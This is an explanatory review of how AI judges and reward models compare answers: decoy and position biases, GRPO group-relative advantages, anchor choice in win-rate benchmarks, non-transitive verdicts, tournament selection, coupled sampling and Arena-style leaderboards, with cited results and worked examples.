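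Newer judges still respond to features that shouldn't matter. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges two answers with the same content but added source labels and other signs of evidence to one, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the labeled answer 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed the preference for labels, but they also led judges to declare ties when one answer had visibly better reasoning. The experiment used only pairs, so it is indirect evidence about decoys.

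### Models that see the other candidates but don't use them

A setwise judge is useful only if it compares the candidates well. Li and colleagues tested how well such judges do this, using eight ways of scoring candidates, all built on Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Three setwise versions read all the candidates in one prompt, and four pointwise versions read each candidate in a separate prompt. The eighth, Candidate Attention, also reads each candidate separately, but a small added network combines information about all of them before giving the scores. They trained six versions on general decision tasks and left one setwise and one pointwise version untrained.

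They tested every version on 9,156 decisions from five benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of one trained version of each kind. The Mind2Web figures cover only cases where a correct web page element was among the candidates.

| Benchmark | Setwise | Pointwise | Candidate Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool (choosing tools) | 85.2% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| BFCL (choosing functions) | 83.6% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
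| Mind2Web, up to 16 web page elements | 26.3% | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| Mind2Web, up to 64 web page elements | 8.5% | 15.1% | 15.2% |
| Open-Jev (mixed agent decisions) | 60.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| JevBench (mixed agent decisions) | 72.9% | 74.2% | 71.6% |

On BFCL, the setwise model's advantage comes mostly from yes-or-no questions about whether the available functions can handle a request, which have little to do with comparing candidates. The right answer is "yes" for only 16.5% of these questions, but the pointwise model answered "yes" to 52.3% of them and the setwise model to 26.1%. The two models' scores were close when choosing one function from several, at 93.4% for setwise and 91.1% for pointwise.

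The pointwise model's lead on Open-Jev is partly an artefact as well. One game in the benchmark offers the same seven moves at every step, and the same move is nearly always right. The pointwise model chose it 89.5% of the time. The setwise model, which answers with a letter, only picked letters that stood for other moves. On Mind2Web with 64 elements, the setwise model had to use 40 labels it hadn't seen in training.

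The paired reversal tests are more informative. Each question comes in two versions that differ in one candidate, and that difference reverses the correct choice between two other candidates. One task asks for the tool with the median fee. The other lists tools in which every function but one appears twice, in different words, and asks for the tool whose function appears only once. The model passes a pair only if it answers both versions correctly, which no deterministic pointwise scorer can do.

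The experimenters varied the number of tasks of this kind in the training data. They also ran a shifted test, with number ranges, tool functions and wording that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows the share of pairs with both answers correct.

| Reversal tasks in training | Setwise, standard test | Setwise, shifted test | Candidate Attention, standard test | Candidate Attention, shifted test |
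|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 81.0% | 8.6% | 0% |

With ordinary training, the setwise model could read every candidate but almost never got both versions right. When reversal tasks made up a tenth of the training data, it solved nearly all the standard pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary decisions fell only from 85.9% to 85.2%. Candidate Attention could read the same candidates but learned far less. In one run with a lower learning rate, it solved 79.3% of the standard pairs but only 3.3% of the shifted ones.

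Li and colleagues call these results exploratory because they used one small model and had looked at the test sets before the final experiments. A larger model may find medians without special training. Still, developers can't assume that a judge compares answers well just because it sees them in the same prompt. Decoys and the order of the answers may affect its judgments whether or not it has learned to make useful comparisons.

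### How people judge one answer or several

People's judgements also depend on whether they see one option or several. In a 1996 study, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the new-looking dictionary offered more.

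Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries.

Comparing AI answers can make both important and trivial differences easier to notice. A rater who reads one answer about a medicine may not notice that it omits a serious side effect, but will notice if a second answer mentions it, so the comparison gives the better judgement. A comparison can also draw attention to small differences in layout that a user who sees only one answer would never notice. Separate ratings may better predict how satisfied that user will be.

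Ratings and choices can even conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work from 1971 in which people preferred A to B when they had to choose, but gave B the higher rating. A developer could therefore train different reward models from the same people, depending on whether they were asked to choose or to rate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations are prominent at the time. They think this matters most for value-laden questions, and that judgements are more stable when one answer is clearly better.

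In two datasets of human feedback on AI, excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Unstable judgements can therefore affect the data substantially, but these results don't measure how much of the instability comes from seeing other answers.

### Rewards relative to a group

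Even when a scorer looks at each answer alone, training can make the reward depend on the other answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, draws several answers to a prompt and compares their scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, give the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

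An answer with a score of 0.6 can get either treatment.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.163 | +1.22 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.163 | −1.22 |

(Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of answers, which gives +1.00 and −1.00.)

GRPO applies the same subtraction and division to every score in a group, so their order never changes. But it can reinforce a bad answer because the others were worse, or discourage a good one because the others were better.

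Subtracting a shared baseline is still useful because it makes training less noisy. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, each with probability 50%, and a single parameter controls the choice. Raising the parameter makes A more likely. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, drawing A adds 0.5 times A's reward to the parameter, and drawing B subtracts 0.5 times B's reward. If A's reward is 11 and B's is 10, the updates are as follows.

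| Baseline subtracted | Update if the model draws A | Update if the model draws B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both methods move the parameter in the right direction on average, but without a baseline a single draw of B moves it a long way in the wrong direction. The average stays the same for any constant baseline $b$, because the probabilities $p(y)$ of all possible answers add up to 1:

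$$\sum_y p(y)\, b\, \nabla \log p(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The group's mean isn't quite a constant, since it includes the answer's own score. With $G$ independently drawn answers, this multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$ but doesn't change its direction.

A baseline also solves a problem with Bradley-Terry scores. Comparisons determine these scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. Otherwise, a prompt could have a large influence on training just because its scores happened to be high.

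The argument above doesn't justify dividing by the standard deviation, which is a separate step. The division is convenient, though, because it cancels any stretching of the whole scale. In the log-ratio formula for rewards learned from best-of-N data, a larger N multiplies the gaps between long answers by about N − 1. The division removes that factor, so rewards learned with N = 2 and N = 8 would lead to the same advantages.

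But the division also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the scorer's error is larger than 0.01, training responds to noise as strongly as to a real difference in quality.

### Rewards based on rank

When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens when the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward also does not depend on the reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the model's working leads to −11, but its final answer is 10, which is correct and earns the full reward.

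Their solution is to have a judge read all the correct answers to a prompt together and rank them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If there are $k$ correct answers, and a given one ranks above $b$ of them and ties with $c$, its score is

$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}c}{k - 1}$$

This is the answer's win rate against the other correct answers, with ties counted as half a win. The average is always one half, and the method subtracts it to get a bonus or penalty. If the judge puts A first, B and C joint second, and D last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A gains 0.5, D loses 0.5, and B and C get no adjustment. After adding 1 for a correct final answer, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get 0, so even the lowest-ranked correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

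Jia and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that works with images and text, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. They counted how often the final answer was correct, and how often it was both correct and consistent with the reasoning, as judged by another language model.

| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
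| Reward for correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus a reward model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a judge that scores each answer alone | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Plus a judge that ranks the correct answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The correctness reward alone produced more correct answers, but almost no more that were both correct and consistent. Groupwise ranking improved the last column most, and adding a pointwise judge achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the other answers, because the pointwise judge scored every answer while the ranking judge considered only the correct ones, and the ranking rewards always averaged zero.

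Ranking also discards information about how good the answers are. If four correct answers all have poor reasoning, the best of them still gets a 0.5 bonus unless the judge declares a tie.

### Scoring every answer in one pass

Yang and colleagues developed a faster way to score a group of answers. Their reward model reads the prompt once, then all the answers with a separator between them, and produces a score at the end of each answer. With four answers to a question about a video, this was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately, because the model processed the video only once. For questions about images, it was about twice as fast.

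The model processes text from left to right, so each answer's score can depend only on the prompt, the answer itself and the answers before it. The first answer's score is effectively pointwise, while the last answer's score can depend on all the others. Reordering the answers can therefore change their scores and possibly the winner. For example, a decoy added after four other answers can't affect their scores, but the same decoy placed first can affect all four and so change the result.

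During training, Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a particular position. This doesn't guarantee that an answer gets the same score in every order. A developer could average the scores over several orders, as Li and colleagues did in one of their checks. With four answers, four rotations would put each answer in every position once, but this takes as many passes as scoring the answers separately, so it gives up most of the time saved by scoring them together.

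The experimenters compared the single-pass model with a pointwise reward model trained on the same 73,000 examples. When both started from Molmo2-4B, a small model that handles images and video, the single-pass model averaged 64.8% accuracy on six benchmarks and the pointwise model averaged 54.0%. When both started from Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and the pointwise model did better on the three benchmarks that compare pairs of answers about images. The two models also had different training objectives, so seeing the other answers may not explain the whole gap.

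Yang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, with four answers in each group. On WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the model's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with the single-pass reward model, but only to 55.8% with the pointwise one. The pointwise reward model was already much less accurate when trained from Molmo2-4B, which could by itself explain the weaker result. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the single-pass model's comparative scores, but GRPO makes any scores comparative by subtracting the group's mean.

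## Win rates against a fixed baseline

The n/(n + 1) win rate for best-of-n is measured against one fixed opponent, the base model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, rank models from different companies in a similar way. Every model answers the same prompts, and a judge compares each answer with the answer from a chosen model, the anchor. A model's score is usually its win rate against the anchor.

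Evaluators use an anchor mainly to reduce the number of judgements they need. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. For that many models, comparing every pair takes 11 times as many judgements as using one anchor.

| | One anchor | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 21 | 231 |
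| Comparisons on 750 prompts | 15,750 | 173,250 |
| Extra comparisons for a 23rd model | 750 | 16,500 |

An anchor also makes each score independent of the other models on the list. If the prompts, judge and anchor stay the same, adding a third model can't reverse the order of two others, the way adding green reversed blue and red. Changing the anchor can still reverse their order.

As models improve, an old anchor loses to nearly all of them, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to keep matching the anchor to the models they are ranking. Scores from before and after a change of anchor aren't comparable. Suppose two models win 90% and 95% of their comparisons with the old anchor, and the new anchor beats the old one 70% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each model's odds of winning fall by a factor of 7/3. The win rates become 79% and 89%, so the gap between the models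 roughly doubles even though neither has changed.

### Twenty-two anchors compared

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five openly available models as judges. For each pair of answers, a judge chose one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer, through a tie, to a clear win for the other. They first had every judge compare all 231 pairs of the 22 models, which took 866,250 comparisons, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's verdicts. They then ranked the models again using each one in turn as the anchor.

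These rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and rankings that disagree on half the pairs score 0. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for one of two models' answers.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking, best anchor | All-pairs ranking, worst anchor | Human ranking, best anchor | Human ranking, worst anchor |
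|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor reversed only five of the 231 pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, while the worst reversed 21. OpenAI's o3 was the worst anchor for every judge on both measures, and DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking put it first. The weakest models also made poor anchors. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models, Falcon 40B was the worst anchor, at 0.600, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B both reached 0.964.

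For DeepSeek-V3, the best and worst anchors differ in agreement with people by 0.19 according to the paper's text, but by 0.26 according to its full results. The choice of anchor usually matters less than either figure suggests, because the average anchor reached 0.480 and the all-pairs ranking only 0.495. Six anchors agreed with people better than the all-pairs ranking did, including Qwen3 235B, which was the third-worst anchor for reproducing that ranking. It therefore seems easier to identify a bad anchor than to pick the best one.

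Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. When all pairs were compared, agreement with people ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a difference of 0.18. The difference between the best and worst anchors was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. But there were 22 anchors and only five judges, and the larger group would normally have the wider range. Leaving out o3 reduces the difference between the best and worst anchors to 0.13–0.20.

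A model's place in the all-pairs ranking depends on its wins against the other 21 models, so adding ten more versions of Qwen3 could change the order of two models from other companies. The all-pairs data also includes the 21 pairs with the anchor, which guarantees some agreement between the two rankings.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found signs of the problem in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They tried each of 18 models as the anchor and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. With most of the strong judges, stronger anchors led to worse agreement. They didn't find a similar drop with weak anchors, perhaps because they had chosen only models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena.

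### Why very strong and very weak anchors are uninformative

An anchor helps separate two models on a prompt only if they get different verdicts against it. Suppose the judge allows only wins and losses, and the anchor beats $k$ of the other 21 models on some prompt. The anchor then separates each of the $k$ models that lost to it from each of the $21-k$ models that beat it, which is $k(21-k)$ of the 210 pairs.

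| Models that the anchor beats | Pairs separated | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 | 38 | 18% |
| 16 | 80 | 38% |
| 11 | 110 | 52% |
| 2 | 38 | 18% |

Even the best possible anchor, one in the middle of the group, leaves almost half the pairs undecided on each prompt. In the experiment, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts show that o3 is strong but don't help rank the other 21 models by wins and losses.

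Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as how often two models get different verdicts against it, averaged over all prompts and pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was 45.5% for o3, 50.9% for the low-ranking Llama 4 Maverick, and 61.1% for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 anchors. Even though o3 won outright on two-thirds of the prompts, its figure is this high because the measure counts a slight loss and a clear loss as different verdicts. The win rates and Bradley-Terry fits don't use that distinction, so 45.5% probably overstates how much o3's comparisons contributed to the ranking.

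More informative anchors produced rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation between anchors. But informativeness can't be the only test of an evaluation, because a judge that picked verdicts at random would often give two models different verdicts, which would make its anchors look highly informative.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a good judge with an even finer scale might separate more pairs. But Gao and colleagues found that five-level verdicts nearly always gave worse rankings than a plain choice of the better answer. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, the rank correlation with people fell from 0.90 for the plain choice to 0.50 for five-level verdicts.

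### How many prompts a close comparison needs

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know which of two models is better, and has compared both with the same anchor. The sign test discards every prompt on which they got the same verdict, then counts how often each model did better on the rest. If the better model comes out ahead on a share $p$ of these informative prompts, the usual approximation for the number needed is

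$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal. For $p = 0.55$, the formula gives 617 informative prompts. The evaluator divides this by the anchor's informativeness to get the total number of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated the totals for the most and least informative anchors.

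| Share of informative prompts on which the better model is ahead | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 split with either anchor, but not a 55–45 split. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. With an anchor of average informativeness, it needs 930 prompts instead of 1,143 to detect a 55–45 split, still more than the benchmark has.

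The number of prompts needed is probably higher. The calculation uses an anchor's average informativeness over all pairs, but two similar models will tend to get the same verdict more often than an average pair. Ranking 22 models also involves 231 comparisons. If many of the models were equally good, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison would likely produce several false alarms, so the evaluator would need a stricter test and more prompts.

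### When to use an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor where something simpler will do. For example, a researcher who has developed a new training method usually wants to know whether it beats a particular older one. The new method is then a natural anchor, and the researcher can compare it directly with each alternative without ranking the alternatives against one another.

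With three models, comparing every pair takes three judgements per prompt, the same as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With four or more, the evaluator should ask whether a full ranking is necessary. A paper that proposes a method, plus an enhanced version and one that uses less compute, may need only a few specific comparisons and can report the win rate for each.

If a full ranking is necessary, they recommend an anchor of middling ability. Existing leaderboards can help evaluators rule out the strongest and weakest models, and evaluators can check their choice with a small trial. In their tests, verdicts on 10 random prompts and at least eight models predicted the anchors' full informativeness with a correlation above 0.91. They also ask evaluators to publish the anchor's informativeness with the results.

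Whether an anchor is middling depends on the models it is compared with. An anchor that suits a broad leaderboard may lose to all of the five strongest models, so comparing those five requires a stronger anchor.

### When two anchors give different orders

An anchor lets an evaluator rank two models without comparing them directly. This relies on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A would beat B. A judge can violate this assumption. On one prompt, for example, a judge might prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. If C is the anchor, B wins and A loses, so B gets the higher score even though the judge prefers A's answer to B's. The evaluator wouldn't notice, because the benchmark never compares A with B.

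Two anchors can also produce different rankings when the judge is perfectly consistent. In the next example, half the prompts are about maths and half are about writing. The judge always prefers the answer with the higher quality score.

| Model | Maths quality | Writing quality | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
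| X (anchor) | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Y (anchor) | 0 | 2 | – | – |

Anchor X writes so badly that both models beat it on every writing prompt, so only the maths prompts separate them and A ranks first. Anchor Y is bad at maths, so only the writing prompts separate them and B ranks first. The choice of anchor therefore partly determines which prompts affect the ranking. Like the voters in a majority cycle, each prompt gives a consistent ranking, but the combined results don't fit any single list of scores.

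Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but argue that averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the effect enough for a useful ranking. Their argument is reasonable for errors that differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging doesn't help in the example with maths and writing, because more prompts of the same two kinds would give the same win rates.

### How often judges contradict themselves

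*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits an earlier study by Yi Xu, Laura Ruis, Tim Rocktäschel and Robert Kirk with identifying the problem. With GPT-4 as the judge, that study found that changing the baseline could change the ranking. Trying six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

Yu and colleagues measured non-transitivity in another judge, Qwen2.5-Max, using AlpacaEval's prompts. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. They counted a group of three or more answers as non-transitive if a chain of wins or ties led from every answer to every other one, unless every pair in the group tied. About 68% of the answers belonged to a non-transitive group.

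This doesn't mean that 68% of the judge's preferences form cycles. Suppose that a judge ranks 14 answers in perfect order, except that it prefers the last answer to the first. A chain of preferences connects every answer to every other, so the measure is 100%. But only 12 of the 364 possible sets of three answers, about 3%, form a cycle.

Ties can inflate the figure as well. Suppose A beats B in both orders, but position bias makes the verdicts on A against C and B against C depend on which answer comes first. The three answers count as a non-transitive group even though there is no cycle of clear preferences, and the judge may just be unable to tell C from either of the others.

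In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini to compare answers on separate aspects, such as logic or factual accuracy, and checked sets of three answers for cycles. Between 89% and 98% of the sets were transitive, depending on the model and the aspect. The baseline is 75%, the share expected from a judge that decided every pair by tossing a coin.

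Ordinary mistakes could account for the remaining cycles. If three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability $p$, independently, the chance of a cycle is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of cases. The rates that Guan and Du observed, roughly 2% to 11%, correspond to error rates of about 3% to 12%. The cycles could therefore be random errors, but they could also reflect a stable cyclic preference. Repeating the comparisons with fresh samples of the judge's reasoning would help to distinguish the two, because random errors would change between repeats while a stable cycle would remain.

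Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it much more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, then repeated the training without the roughly 20% of verdicts that conflicted with a consistent order. The share of answers in non-transitive groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human annotators improved by only 0.6%.

### All pairs or several anchors

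Comparing all pairs of models removes the dependence on a single anchor and reveals cycles, but for n models it costs about n/2 times as much as comparing each with a baseline. The money may be better spent on more prompts. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of judgements, using more prompts gave better rankings than making more comparisons on each prompt.

They also found that comparing every model with one anchor, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, often worked about as well as comparing all pairs of models. With GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.953 for the anchor and 0.944 for all pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, all pairs did better, at 0.934 compared with 0.899 for the anchor.

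High correlations like these depend partly on which models are in the group. A judge can easily rank a very good model above a very bad one, and a group with many such pairs makes any method look accurate. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, agreement with people fell sharply for almost every method. This may partly explain why Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose 22 models were mostly strong, found much lower agreement.

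Using several anchors is a compromise. In the experiments of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one randomly chosen anchor had an average agreement of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 for the strongest model. Adding more anchors to the random one raised agreement further, but could add at most 0.08, less than the 0.10 gained by replacing the strongest model with a random one. Still, a few anchors with different strengths would reduce the problem in the maths and writing example, where models A and B both have a win rate of 75% when averaged over X and Y.

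### Tournaments among sampled answers

Pairwise comparison can also choose the winner in best-of-n. Guan and Du use a knockout tournament, which takes seven matches for eight answers. In each match, several judges compare the two answers in both orders, each judging a single aspect, and the answer with more votes advances.

The draw in a knockout tournament can determine the winner. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the answer that goes straight to the final always wins. When A goes straight to the final, B beats C and then loses to A. The same pattern holds for B and C.

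Judging mistakes also matter more in a knockout, because an answer that loses once is out. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to complete the last move of a chess game by naming a legal square. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the judges chose the correct one 87.9% of the time. If only one of eight answers is correct, it has to win three matches to be selected. If the matches are independent, it has a 0.879³, or 68%, chance of doing so.

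Guan and Du compared several formats on 300 of these chess problems. In double elimination, an answer is out after two losses. A Swiss tournament pairs answers with similar records for a fixed number of rounds. The all-pairs format compares every answer with every other and outputs the one with the most wins.

| Method | Matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, without selection | 0 | 57.3% |
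| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| All pairs | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect choice among the eight answers | – | 80.0% |

Guan and Du conclude that the knockout provides most of the benefit of comparing all pairs. By these figures, the knockout achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over a single answer, while comparing all pairs achieves about four-fifths. Comparing all pairs gains another 5.7 points but requires four times as many matches, which could be worthwhile when a wrong answer has serious consequences.

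Across five random draws of the knockout, accuracy on the chess problems varied only between 68.7% and 71.3%. On a set of 93 competition maths problems, it varied between 36.6% and 40.9%, a wider range than the tournament's 3.2-point lead over the next-best method in the main results. The draw therefore has a minor effect on some tasks, but not on all.

The question the judges were asked had a larger effect than the format. When Guan and Du replaced the separate aspects with a general question about which solution was better, asked five times per match, the knockout's accuracy on the chess problems fell from 70.0% to 61.7%. Because each judge reads two answers twice, the knockout can use about four times as much input text as having the same judges approve or reject each answer separately. Later rounds also can't start until earlier ones finish.

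### Giving two models the same random numbers

Luck in sampling affects win rates too. Suppose two identical models each give a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If they answer independently, each wins a quarter of the comparisons on average, and half are ties. An evaluator may need many prompts to discover that the models are equally good.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose using the same random numbers for both models. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, each token's random number is the same for both models, so identical models write identical answers, and similar models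 often do. Each model still gives every answer as often as before, and only the pairing of answers changes.

Suppose one model gives the good answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. If their answers are independent, the better model wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. If the answers are one token each and coupled, meaning both models sample with the same random numbers, the better model wins 10% and never loses, because any random numbers that produce a good answer from the weaker model also produce one from the stronger model. The difference between wins and losses is 10 percentage points in both cases.

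With three or more models, coupling can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts that each have one good and one bad answer. The last two columns show each model's average win rate against the other two.

| Model | Good answers, first prompt | Good answers, second prompt | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
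| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Independent sampling ranks C first and A last, while coupled sampling ranks A first and B last. These are exact probabilities, so more data wouldn't remove the difference. But the difference depends on counting only outright wins. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models A, C, B, which matches the order of their average chances of giving a good answer (70%, 69.5% and 69%). When answers can have more than two levels of quality, coupling can also change the difference between wins and losses, so counting ties as half-wins may not always make the methods agree.

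Corvelo Benz and colleagues then tested six versions of Llama on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and ten sets of random numbers. One was an 8-billion-parameter model, and another was the same model compressed to eight bits per parameter. With independent sampling, these two had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate. With coupled sampling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked clearly first. The win rates, which again counted only outright wins, fell partly because there were more ties, including 24% more between these two models.

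On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, coupling two models by sampling from both with the same random numbers doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but it can make the estimate less noisy. Coupling closely related models gave the same precision with up to 75% fewer samples. It made almost no difference for very different models, because sharing random numbers didn't make them succeed or fail together.

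The method needs each model's token probabilities, and its current form requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. It is therefore better suited to a developer comparing versions of one model than to a public benchmark whose anchor comes from another company.

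## Leaderboards and the models they include

A public leaderboard compares models with one another instead of with a single anchor, so a model's rank can depend on which other models the organisers include, how often each pair is compared, and how many entries each company submits. The best-known example is Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

### From votes to ranks

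A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena could rank models by their plain win rates, but as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out, a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look better than it is. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which adjusts for the strength of each opponent. It reports the scores on the scale of chess ratings, where

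$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. The gaps near the top are far smaller. When Hays, Li and colleagues looked at the site for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. That is a gap of 56 points, or an average of about three points between neighboring places.

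Chance variation in the votes can easily move a score by more than three points. If a model's battles are close to even and its opponents' scores are already accurate, its score after $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes. Two models three points apart would each need roughly 100,000 votes before an evaluator could tell them apart at the usual 95% confidence level. Arena has always published confidence intervals beside its scores, and LMArena later added a "rank spread" to each model's rank.

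### When a third model changes the order

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes the voters correctly and the number of votes is unlimited. The fitted gap between models A and B then equals the true gap, whatever other models are in the pool. Adding a strong model then moves weaker models down a place but can't reverse the order of any two of them. The fitted gaps also don't depend on how often each pair is compared, provided a chain of battles connects every model to every other.

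With real voters, a third model can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose A beats B in 55% of their battles. C loses to both, but more heavily to B, perhaps because C is poor at the prompts B handles best. With 100 votes on each pair, the wins are as follows.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 60 | 115 |
| B | 45 | – | 80 | 125 |
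| C | 40 | 20 | – | 60 |

A ranks first without C, but B ranks first when C is included, because Bradley-Terry fitting with equal numbers of votes orders models by total wins, as it did with the colours.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair of models is compared. The fit ties A and B when each is compared with C half as often as with the other. If comparisons with C are less frequent than that, A ranks first, and if they are more frequent, B does.

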